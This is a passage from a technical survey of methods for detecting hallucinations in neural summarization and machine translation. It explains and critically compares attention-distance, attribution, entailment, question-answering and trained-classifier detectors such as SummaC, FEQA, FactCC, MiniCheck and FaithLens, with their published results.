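The nearest-neighbour classifier finds the 20 labelled entities with features most similar to the new entity's and gives it their most common label. One version predicts whether an entity is hallucinated, and another predicts whether it is factual, which includes both supported entities and true additions.

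| Method | Accuracy, hallucinated or not | Accuracy, factual or not |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| Overlap plus a comparison of the two probabilities | 74.2% | 84.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 93.1% | 91.0% |

The method in the second row rejects an entity if it is absent from the article and its prior is higher than its posterior.

For detecting hallucination, the classifier is barely more accurate than checking whether the name appears in the article (93.1% against 92.9%). All six accuracies are consistent with a test set of 608 entities, and if that was its size, the difference is a single entity. The test also left out intrinsic hallucinations, which the word-overlap check would miss because the name does appear in the article. They made up only 1.9% of the annotated entities, so including them would have changed the accuracy little.

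The probabilities help separate true additions from false ones, which word overlap cannot do because neither kind is in the article. Still, about 85% of the annotated entities were factual once the intrinsic hallucinations were removed, so a program that accepted every entity as factual would score slightly higher than either simple method and only six points lower than the classifier. In a separate test with three labels, the classifier found only 56% of the false additions, and it was right about 71% of the entities it labelled as false additions.

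Cao and colleagues also removed one feature at a time and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. Without the overlap feature, hallucination F1 fell from 91.9 to 74.8. Without the posterior, hallucination F1 fell only to 91.1, but factuality F1 fell from 81.8 to 70.3. The posterior is high for supported entities and for many true additions, because the XSum-trained model has learned some of the background that journalists add. False additions tend to have both a low prior and a low posterior.

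The classifier can also guide training. Cao and colleagues penalized BART for learning any entity in the references that the classifier judged to be false. The share of entities in BART's summaries that were absent from the article fell from 42.0% to 37.2%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.1 to 44.6. A stronger penalty lowered the share to 32.8% and ROUGE-1 to 43.0.

### Distance between attention patterns

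A decoder that ignores the source often puts most of its attention on a few uninformative positions, such as a full stop. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) used this pattern to build a detector that needs no labelled examples. For each translation, the detector averages the last decoder layer's cross-attention weights over all heads and output steps. The result, $\pi$, has one value per source position, and the values add up to one.

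The detector then measures how far $\pi$ is from a normal pattern by the *Wasserstein distance*. If each pattern is a row of piles of sand, this distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the cost of moving it. One version compares $\pi$ with an even spread over the $n$ source positions and charges the same for every move. The distance is then half the sum of the absolute differences:

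$$W(\pi, u) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

The other version compares $\pi$ with the pattern $r$ of a good translation and charges by the number of positions moved. This distance is the sum of the differences between the running totals:

$$W_1(\pi, r) = \sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{j}(\pi_i - r_i)\right|$$

The table gives invented attention patterns over four source positions. The good translation used for comparison has the pattern 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30.

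| Pattern | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 (full stop) | Distance to even spread | Distance to good translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Mostly on the first word | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| Mostly on the full stop | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

In the last row, the distance to an even spread is half of 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.60, which is 0.60. A high distance is a sign of hallucination. The two concentrated patterns are equally far from an even spread but at different distances from the good translation, because distance from the good translation also depends on where the attention is.

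For the second version, Guerreiro and colleagues collected the attention patterns of 250,000 translations that scored high for quality. The detector compares each new translation's pattern with up to 1,000 of these, taken from translations of similar length, and averages the four smallest distances. A combined version uses the distance to an even spread of attention for extreme cases and the distance to good translations for the rest.

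The usual measure of such detectors is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen output without a hallucination. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results on the annotated German-English translations. The last column is the share of translations without hallucinations that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

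| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 59% |
| Distance to even spread | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 72% |
| Distance to good translations | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 48% |
| Combined distances | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 48% |
| LaBSE, a separate sentence-similarity model | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 27% |

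The combined detector outperforms log-probability mainly on oscillatory translations. It does no better on strongly detached translations, which keep some of the source's content.

The false alarm rate is high for practical use. Of the 3,415 translations, 294 are hallucinations, so if a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 48% of the rest, only about one in seven of its flags is correct. The false alarm rate should be lower on ordinary text, because this corpus includes correct translations only if some detector flagged them. But hallucinations are also far rarer in ordinary text, so most flags could still be wrong.

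The method did not transfer well to another model. Dale and colleagues reproduced the German-English results, but on the NLLB translations in *HalOmi* the attention distance detected hallucinations at close to chance level. NLLB puts a lot of attention on the marker at the end of the source, but leaving out this marker did not improve the results significantly. The attention distance did give some indication of omissions.

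### Attention across layers and in summaries

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) extended the analysis to all six decoder layers of the German-English model. It also added a score for how consistently the decoder attends most to the same source position. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

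| Score | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to even spread, all layers | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Distance to even spread, last layer only | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Distance to good translations | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Consistency of the top position | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The mean distance from a uniform distribution was higher for hallucinated translations (0.296) than for correct ones (0.249). This agrees with the original paper, which treats a high distance as the warning sign, but contradicts the description of the method, which treats a low distance as the warning sign.

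The last layer did much worse here than in the original study, which used only that layer. A likely reason is the order of the averaging. The original detector averages the attention over all steps and then measures the distance, whereas Onyshchuk and colleagues measured the distance at each step and then averaged. Suppose a decoder translates four words and puts all its attention on a different word at each step. Its average attention is even, so the original method gives a distance of 0, but the same formula gives 0.75 at each step. A decoder that attends to the same word throughout gets 0.75 with either method, so measuring at each step doesn't distinguish the two decoders.

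Attention changed less from step to step in hallucinated translations, where the mean distance between consecutive attention patterns was 0.082, compared with 0.124 in correct ones. Hallucinated translations also had unusually concentrated attention from the first step, so a detector might be able to stop a translation early, although Onyshchuk and colleagues did not test such a detector.

They then applied the distance to an even spread to 1,116 news summaries from the AggreFact benchmark. With attention from T5-base, the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, where 50% is chance. Flan-T5-large raised this to 58.5%, while MiniCheck, a supervised checker, reached 72.1%. The attention detector scored this low even though the researchers chose its threshold on the test data, which favours it. When they trained a classifier on attention scores from CNN/DailyMail and tested it on XSum,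 its balanced accuracy was 44.2%, below chance.

Part of the problem may be that AggreFact collects summaries from several systems. When another model wrote the summary, T5-base's attention shows how T5-base processes the text, not what the original model attended to. A fairer test would use the attention of the model that wrote each summary.

### How much the source contributes

Attribution methods estimate how much a source word affects the output, which attention weights do not show. Voita and colleagues used one such method to study reliance on the prefix. The simplest way to detect hallucinations with these methods is to look for a low total contribution from the source. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), this total dropped when the researchers provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix.

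Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested the same measure on the German-English translations, where the hallucinations arose naturally. The precision figures below are the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUROC, all | Precision, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
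|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.83 | 13.9% | 0.94 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 0.85 | 12.5% | 0.99 | 67.4% |

Source contribution doubles the precision for fully detached translations but makes little difference for hallucinations as a whole. The score averages over all output tokens, so the supported part of a partly hallucinated translation can hide the hallucinated part. It ranks the two *HalOmi* examples correctly, with a source share of 0.69 for "Kemet." and 0.23 for the sentence about the bill.

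Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, found a different pattern in hallucinations they induced by misspelling or capitalizing words in English sentences or inserting an extra token. They kept about 2,200 cases in which the change turned a good Chinese translation into a hallucination. The source's total contribution was slightly higher for the hallucinations, by about 0.1. But a few source tokens, mostly near the beginning, supplied most of it, and their shares hardly changed from one decoding step to the next.

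The two studies' results conflict on the total contribution. The studies used different attribution methods and examined different kinds of hallucination, and neither ran both methods on the same translations.

Xu and colleagues measured how little the source contributions changed by taking the cosine similarity between those at neighbouring steps. With two source words, contributions of (0.8, 0.2) followed by (0.7, 0.3) have a similarity of 0.99, while (0.8, 0.2) followed by (0.2, 0.8) gives 0.47. They used these similarities, along with the contributions of the first and last few source tokens, in a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters, which they trained on about 1,000 translations of altered sentences. They tested it on 423 translations of German legal texts and 408 Chinese translations of English talks, all from unaltered sources.

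| Detector | AUROC, German-English | AUROC, English-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Source contributions | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Source contributions without the similarities | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| The same features computed from attention | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| The model's own probability | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The classifier's success depends mostly on the similarities between steps. Attention weights are a poor substitute for contributions, even with the same features and training data.

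The result for the model's own probability contradicts the German-English comparison, in which log-probability ranked first. An AUROC of 0.38 means that hallucinations usually had a higher probability than other translations. Xu and colleagues found that faithful translations with rare words could score low and hallucinations made of common words could score high. Their texts also differed from the models' training data, unlike those in the German-English comparison. This may matter because, in Wang and Sennrich's experiments on such text, the model gave correct translations and unrelated sentences about the same probability after the first few words. But log-probability worked fairly well on *HalOmi*, which also included text unlike the training data, so the type of text may not fully explain the contradiction.

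Xu and colleagues also ran a small test on 10,000 English news sentences, where hallucinations should be rare. Of the 20 translations that the classifier ranked as most likely to be hallucinations, 45% were. Nine translations were flagged by both the classifier and a sentence-similarity model, and 89% of those were hallucinations. They did not check the remaining translations, so the number of missed hallucinations is unknown.

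### Detection word by word

A score for a whole output does not show which words are wrong. Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, scored each token in BART's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. They chose this dataset because its references, unlike those of XSum, do not contain unusually many hallucinations. BART's summaries of these articles also copy many phrases, and the detector starts by matching them with the source:

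1. The detector links a summary token to a source position if the same token stands there and the position has one of the four highest attention weights.
2. Neighbouring tokens vote on missing or doubtful links, since the words of a copied phrase should link to consecutive positions.
3. The detector scores the sentence by the share of its tokens that have a link. It also scores each unlinked phrase by the entropy of BART's prediction.

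The detector gives each phrase a score of $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the phrase's first token. A low score suggests that the phrase is invented. The score is 1 when the model is certain of that token and 0.25 when the entropy is 3 bits. The detector uses only the first token because the rest of an invented phrase is easy to predict once the phrase has begun, so only the first token tends to have high entropy.

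Marfurt and Henderson tested the method on 250 summaries from the FRANK collection and on 150 sentences they chose as likely to contain hallucinations. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all possible thresholds. Random guessing gives an area equal to the share of words that are hallucinated.

| Detector | FRANK summaries | Selected sentences |
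|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.004 | 0.142 |
| Links and entropy | 0.178 | 0.350 |
| Detector of Zhou and colleagues | 0.072 | 0.325 |
| Word overlap | 0.068 | 0.282 |

Detection from the model's probabilities and attention beat the other detectors on both sets, but the scores are low. Only 57 of the 15,700 words in the FRANK summaries were hallucinated, so a few false alarms per summary are enough to make precision very low. Zhou and colleagues' detector was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on data from XSum. Marfurt and Henderson don't expect their method to work on XSum, where models learn to hallucinate regularly.

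Dale and colleagues found source contributions more useful than log-probability for detecting hallucinations in single words of a translation, though log-probability was more useful for whole sentences. In languages with plenty of training data, subtracting a word's log-probability without the source from its ordinary log-probability worked better than using the ordinary log-probability alone. Combining probabilities with contributions worked better than either alone. Log-probability tends to flag words at the beginning of a sentence, while source contribution tends to flag words at the end.

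### Ignoring the source and misusing it

Onyshchuk and colleagues explain the weak result on summaries by distinguishing *retrieval failure*, where the decoder does not draw on the relevant part of the source, from *content misuse*, where it draws on the right passage but misstates it. Attention distances can detect only retrieval failure, because attention may look normal when the decoder misuses content.

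In an example of misuse from Marfurt and Henderson's study, BART's summary says that Mike Tyson "lived in a gaudy, abandoned mansion" in Ohio. The words come from the article, but they describe the house as it is now, not as it was when Tyson lived there. BART can copy "abandoned" from the right place, with focused attention and a large contribution from the source, so detectors that rely on these signals can miss the error. Word overlap does not reveal it either, because the word is in the article.

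Marfurt and Henderson tried to detect such errors with another score. They reasoned that the encoder's self-attention should strongly connect two passages that belong together, so a weak connection might indicate a false combination. The score worked for the Tyson sentence, but overall it was barely better than guessing and made the full detector worse. For intrinsic hallucinations alone, their final method reached only 0.012 on the FRANK summaries and 0.052 on the selected sentences. The best result of any detector they tested was 0.072.

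The AggreFact result fits the distinction but does not prove it, because Onyshchuk and colleagues did not separate the summaries by type of error. They also note that 57.4% is lower than the 0.63 for strongly detached translations, but 57.4% is a balanced accuracy and 0.63 is an AUROC. If the scores of the detached translations and the rest are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.63 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 59% at the best threshold. The detector would then be about as weak on strongly detached translations as on summaries.

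Additions can escape detection in a similar way. In Xu and Durrett's example, the word "minister" alone was enough to make BART add "Cameron". A detector that measures how much the source affects the output would rate "Cameron" as strongly supported, even if the article were about a different minister.

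## Detection with a second model

A separate program can compare an output with its source without access to the model that wrote it, so it also works on text from commercial services. In principle, it can catch errors that can't be detected from the model's own probabilities and attention, such as the false statement about Mike Tyson's mansion. The methods range from searching for matching words to using language models that generate an explanation with each verdict.

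### Matching words with the source

The simplest detector flags every output word that does not occur in the source. In PtGen's summary of the Goldsmith article, it would flag "Nigel" but not "UKIP", because the article mentions UKIP. Some versions check only names. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) ran one of these on a single graphics processor at about 55,900 articles a minute.

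Word matching ignores how words fit together. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that two sentences can differ only in the word "not" and have opposite meanings. If the source contains "not" and the output drops it, a word-matching detector has no new word to flag.

Word matching also flags good paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues tried two looser versions on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. One looks up synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database, and flags a word only if none of its synonyms match those of the source words. The other pairs output words with source words that have similar vectors and flags any word it cannot pair.

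Accepting synonyms led to more flags here, although it should lead to fewer. The published precision and recall imply that the synonym version flagged about 65% of the words in BertS2S's summaries, while exact matching flagged about 30%. Annotators marked 37.5%. One possible reason for the extra flags is that WordNet lacks most people's names, so a name may have no entry to match even when it appears in the article.

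For translations, Zhou and colleagues used an automatically built bilingual dictionary to translate each English output word into Chinese, then searched the source for the Chinese word. This method found only 13% of the hallucinated words in one model's translations, and only 7% of the words it flagged were actually hallucinated.

### Entailment from source to summary

An entailment model compares the meanings of two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, rather than their wording. It estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. To check a summary, researchers use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. A contradiction corresponds roughly to an intrinsic hallucination, and a neutral result to an extrinsic one.

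Early attempts failed. Laban and colleagues cite a test in which ordinary entailment models judged summaries with 52% accuracy, barely above chance. *FEQA* attributes such failures to the models' reliance on shared words. In one of its examples, the source says that staff at a Wrexham hospital were under pressure while ambulances waited outside, but the summary says that inspectors had rated a ward in Wrexham "inadequate". The entailment model gave this unsupported sentence a score of 72.8%.

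Length is another problem. Most entailment datasets pair single sentences, whereas a news article may have 30 or more. Laban and colleagues give an example with four source sentences and three summary sentences, the last of which is unsupported. When an entailment model read both texts whole, it gave a 0.91 probability that the source entailed the summary. They then ran the model on every pair of sentences:

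| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of their method, SummaC-ZS, takes the best support for each summary sentence and averages the results. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and the summary has $N$ sentences, the score is

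$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

In the example this gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985.

In a long summary, averaging the sentence scores can hide an error that the individual scores would reveal. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89, even though the summary contains a hallucination by the standard definition.

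The maximum also depends on a single entailment score, which may be wrong. SummaC-Conv instead counts how many source sentences have scores in each of 50 ranges and learns a weight for each range. With only five ranges, the first summary sentence above would have the counts 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Because the method learns so few weights, 10,000 artificial training examples were enough.

Laban and colleagues also varied how they split the texts. The table gives the balanced accuracy of SummaC-ZS on six collections of annotated summaries, with two entailment models. One model was trained on the MNLI dataset, and the other on MNLI and a newer dataset, VitaminC.

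| Source | Summary | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Sentences | Whole | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting the source and the summary into sentences raised the accuracy of the MNLI model by 14 points but made no difference to the other model. Long inputs are therefore a serious problem for only some entailment models, and better training data can achieve much the same as splitting. Comparing single source sentences with a whole summary worked poorly for both models, since one sentence rarely supports an entire summary.

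Splitting the source into sentences may cause the detector to reject a faithful summary sentence that combines facts from different parts of the source, because no single source sentence supports all of it.

### Questions and answers

Question-answering methods start from the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give the same answers to the same questions. *FEQA* and QAGS, the method of Wang and colleagues, both follow these steps:

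1. A program selects names and noun phrases from the summary as expected answers.
2. A fine-tuned BART writes a question for each one. For "Sally was born in 1958", with "1958" as the expected answer, the question is "When was Sally born?"
3. A fine-tuned BERT looks for the answer in the source.
4. A program measures the word overlap between the answers and averages the results.

FEQA compares the answer from the source with the phrase selected in step 1, while QAGS has BERT answer the question from the summary too and compares the two answers. QAGS generates 100 candidate questions per summary, discards duplicates and questions that BERT can't answer, and keeps the 20 most probable.

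In one FEQA example, an article says that Ross Wallace and Steven Reid could return from injury, but the summary names Dean Marney and Steven Reid. The generated question is clumsy ("Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?"), but BERT still answers "Ross Wallace" from the article, and the mismatch with "Dean Marney" reveals the error.

Wang and colleagues give an example about the 2019 attack near London Bridge. The last column gives an F1 score, calculated here as twice the number of words the two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. As is usual for this measure, "a" and "the" do not count.

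| Question about | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| Time | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| Attacker's name | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Place | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0.00 |

The average is 0.38, which correctly suggests an unfaithful summary. But word overlap is a crude way to compare answers. The wrong name "Faisal Khan" scores 0.50 because the surname matches. *FEQA* mentions the answers "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump", which name the same person but also score 0.50.

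#### How the errors add up

Every step can fail, and one failure is enough to spoil a question. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about XSum summaries by hand.

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The question makes no sense | 8.75% |
| The summary does not answer the question | 3.00% |
| BERT gives a wrong answer from the summary | 1.75% |
| BERT gives a wrong answer from the article | 32.50% |
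| Both answers are right but their wording differs too much | 8.00% |

Between 32.5% and 54% of the questions had at least one of these problems, depending on how much the problems overlapped. For another 8.25%, the article had no answer, usually because the summary contained a hallucination, which is what the method is meant to find.

*FEQA* reports similar results from a check of 100 questions. About 94% of the questions were good, and BERT behaved correctly on 78%, either finding the right answer or finding none when the sentence was unfaithful. The overlap score wrongly penalized correct answers in 16% of cases.

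Most of these faults make a faithful summary look worse than it is. For example, one summary says that researchers studied birds from ancient Egypt. Asked where the birds were found, BERT answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both are correct, but they share no words.

Averaging over 20 questions reduces the effect of random mistakes, but less than it would if the questions were independent. An XSum summary is a single sentence with few names or noun phrases, so QAGS often generates several versions of the same question. If BERT answers one version incorrectly from the article, it may make the same mistake on the others.

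#### Locating the error

The questions should also help show which words are wrong. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes these methods as easier to interpret than entailment models because they check individual entities. Wang and colleagues make a similar claim for QAGS.

*Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (2022) found that methods that check factuality through question answering are extremely poor at locating errors. It also tested whether human-level question writing would help, and concluded that stronger models alone cannot fix the problem.

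One likely reason is that each question repeats other parts of the summary. If the generated question is who could return along with Dean Marney, the article has no correct answer. The method would then flag "Steven Reid", although that name is right and "Dean Marney" is the error.

These methods also mostly generate questions about names and noun phrases, so they can miss a false verb. They are slow as well. On the same hardware, FEQA processed 34 articles a minute, while the two SummaC methods each processed more than 430.

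### Classifiers trained on artificial errors

Another approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of faithful and unfaithful text. People have labelled too few real errors for this, so researchers create artificial ones. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) used fixed rules to create the errors for training their classifier, FactCC.

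Each rule changes a sentence from the source. For example, if an article contains "The council closed 12 libraries in March" and also mentions 30 schools, swapping the number gives "The council closed 30 libraries in March", and negating the sentence gives "The council did not close 12 libraries in March". Other rules swap names or pronouns. The program labels all these versions inconsistent. It also makes paraphrases by translating sentences into another language and back, and labels them consistent.

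The training set has a million examples, half of them consistent. Kryściński and colleagues trained a model to jointly label a summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent, mark the source passage that supports it, and mark any inconsistent words in it. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that the model reached a weighted accuracy of 72.9% on real summaries, about 20 points above an ordinary entailment model. But it failed on summaries that reworded the source heavily.

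#### Letting BART invent the errors

Zhou and colleagues used BART instead of rules, which gives more varied errors and a label for every word. Their method has four steps:

1. A program takes a reference and masks a random share of its words, up to 40% for summaries and 60% for translations. It also replaces some words with random ones.
2. BART fills the gaps without access to the source.
3. The program compares the result with the original and labels each changed or added word as hallucinated.
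4. A pretrained model learns to predict these labels. Zhou and colleagues used RoBERTa for summaries and XLM-R, which covers many languages, for translations.

For example, suppose the reference is "The museum reopened on Monday after a fire". The program masks "Monday" and "fire", and BART writes "The museum reopened on Sunday after a long renovation". To find the changes, the program computes the *edit distance*, the smallest number of words that it must replace, insert or delete to turn one sentence into the other. Here the distance is three, and the labels are:

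| The | museum | reopened | on | Sunday | after | a | long | renovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The labels are sometimes wrong. If BART had replaced "fire" with "blaze", the program would have labelled a good synonym as a hallucination. The program can also label unsupported details as correct, which matters on XSum because most references contain such details. If a reference includes a year that the article lacks and the program doesn't mask it, the year is labelled 0 and the detector learns to accept it.

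During training, the detector receives the source, the original reference and the altered version. Including the reference helped on summaries, but the full reference would make the task too easy because the detector could compare the two versions. Zhou and colleagues therefore hid a random half of the reference's words for summaries and 30% for translations. When they tested the detector on real outputs, they gave it only the source and the output.

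As a further safeguard for translations, they altered another model's translation of the same sentence instead of the reference, so the labels no longer matched the differences from the reference. This raised F1 from 63.7 to 65.8. On summaries, the same approach lowered F1 from 61.7 to 38.2. One likely reason is that the BART summaries used in place of the references already contained hallucinations.

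#### Results on real outputs

The table gives the F1 score for finding hallucinated words, multiplied by 100. The last row, calculated here, is the score of a program that flags every word. If $h$ is the share of words that are hallucinated, this program has a recall of 1 and a precision of $h$, so its F1 is $2h/(1+h)$.

| Detector | PtGen | TConvS2S | TranS2S | BertS2S | Translation, Transformer | Translation, mBART |
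|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 38.9 | 37.9 | 34.5 | 35.8 | 29.5 | 9.9 |
| Word overlap | 57.2 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Synonyms | 59.5 | 63.7 | 58.7 | 53.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Trained detector | 63.7 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 65.8 | 41.9 |
| Trained detector or synonyms | 64.7 | 69.4 | 63.9 | 56.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Flagging every word | 63.1 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 54.6 | 30.7 | 20.0 |

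The trained detector is far better than the alternatives on translations. On summaries, the differences are much smaller, and it beats word overlap by only 0.3 points on those from BertS2S. Across the four summarization systems, it scores about the same as a program that flags every word, and on two of them it scores worse.

F1 is a poor guide here because hallucinated words are so common in these summaries that a detector can score well by flagging most words. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a detector that flags everything, can be calculated from the published precision and recall. The trained detector's balanced accuracy is between 61% and 63% on all four systems. Word overlap scores about 65% on PtGen and BertS2S and about 56% on the other two. The synonym method is only slightly better than chance, at 55% to 56%, so its high F1 scores come mainly from flagging most words. The trained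 detector reaches about 80% on the Transformer's translations.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the detector did not do better on summaries because RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens, so an average of 158 tokens were cut from each article. A fact in the missing part would look like a hallucination. The results fit this explanation, since the detector flagged too many words on all four systems (48.8% instead of 37.5% for BertS2S). Wrong labels caused by unsupported details in the references would have made it flag too few.

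The detector can also label badly spelled text as hallucinated. In a translation about a fever of "102.degree. f.", it flagged the garbled temperature, which the annotators considered faithful.

### How far artificial errors resemble real ones

The main objection to this kind of training is that real models make different mistakes. FactCC's rules replace a name with another from the same article, so they produce intrinsic errors, whereas most errors in XSum summaries are extrinsic. Laban and colleagues found that FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 75.9% on its own test set but only 57.6% on the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues.

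BART's replacements are closer to extrinsic errors, but they don't resemble detached translations. This difference may explain why Zhou and colleagues' detector did poorly on the German-English translations.

Zhou and colleagues showed the value of real errors more directly by training XLM-R to find wrong words in English-German translations, with labels based on human corrections. They trained it on 13,442 labelled translations and, separately, on artificial errors made from the corrected versions and 50,000 other sentences. F1 for wrong words was 50.8 with real errors and 37.1 with artificial ones. The labels cover all translation errors, so the gap could differ for hallucinations alone.

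Error correction has the same problem. Laban and colleagues cite a model that learned to correct summaries with errors inserted by rules but didn't transfer well to the errors that real summarizers make.

#### Changing the source instead of the summary

*MiniCheck* (2024) responds to the problem with a different kind of training data. Its main method leaves the claim alone and changes the document:

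1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one sentence left out. If a separate check by GPT-4 confirms that the fact no longer follows, the claim is unsupported.

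Suppose a document says in one sentence that a company has 120 staff in Oslo and in another that its only other office has 180. Together, the sentences support the claim that the company employs 300 people. Removing the second sentence produces another training example, in which the total is unknown. The claim is the same in both examples, so a classifier has to use the document and can't succeed by recognizing altered wording.

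These documents are still artificial, so the researchers also started from real ones. They divided each document into three parts and had GPT-4 summarize each part in one sentence. They removed sentences from each part one at a time and checked which facts in its summary the remaining text still supported. They also paired each summary with the other two parts of the document, which may support some of the same facts.

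The resulting 14,000 examples train a classifier to combine evidence, which is difficult for methods that compare single sentences. In one interview, a speaker says airlines blame both weather and labour problems, and another speaker accepts weather as an excuse but rejects labour problems. A summary says experts disagree with the airlines about both. To find the error, a detector must combine both speakers' statements and check the two factors separately.

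### Current checkers

The best-known *MiniCheck* model is a version of Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, with 770 million parameters. It was trained on the 14,000 artificial examples and 21,000 from ANLI, a dataset of entailment questions that earlier models had answered wrongly. It gives each pair of sentence and source document a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as support. If there are several documents, support from one is enough. The score doesn't show which words in the sentence are wrong.

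The training data made a large difference. MiniCheck had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on the paper's benchmark, compared with 61.4% for the same Flan-T5 model trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples without the artificial ones. The artificial examples helped the model detect real mistakes, since most of the benchmark's claims come from recent language models and none contain planted errors.

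#### A checker that explains its verdict

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, built a checker that also gives a reason. It is a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The training data include the same two kinds of artificial examples as MiniCheck's and a part of ANLI. These have labels but no explanations, so the researchers had the larger model DeepSeek-V3.2 write its reasoning, an explanation and a label for each example. They kept an example only if it passed three tests:

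- DeepSeek's label matched the one in the dataset.
- The explanation made the untrained Llama model more confident in the correct label.
- Showing the example to the Llama model made it more confident in the correct label for at least half of a varied set of other examples.

Filtering reduced the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. After fine-tuning, the model practised on further claims through reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward. The reward was

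$$R = R_{\text{label}} + R_{\text{explanation}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Each part of the reward is 0 or 1. The model earns the first part for a correct label and the last for following the required format. It earns the explanation part if an untrained Llama model gives the correct label after reading the explanation.

The explanation reward does not guarantee a useful reason, because an explanation that merely states the correct verdict could also lead the other model to the right label. In a comparison of 120 explanations, however, people found those from FaithLens more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. They preferred GPT-4o's explanations slightly more often for readability.

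The final model had an average macro-F1 of 86.4 on 12 test sets. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and hallucinated claims. The score fell to 81.2 without filtering and to 82.6 without reinforcement learning. Removing only the explanation reward lowered it to 85.7, so this reward did little for accuracy. Si and colleagues note that the model takes longer to run than a checker of the same size that gives only a label.

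#### A small model's internal signals

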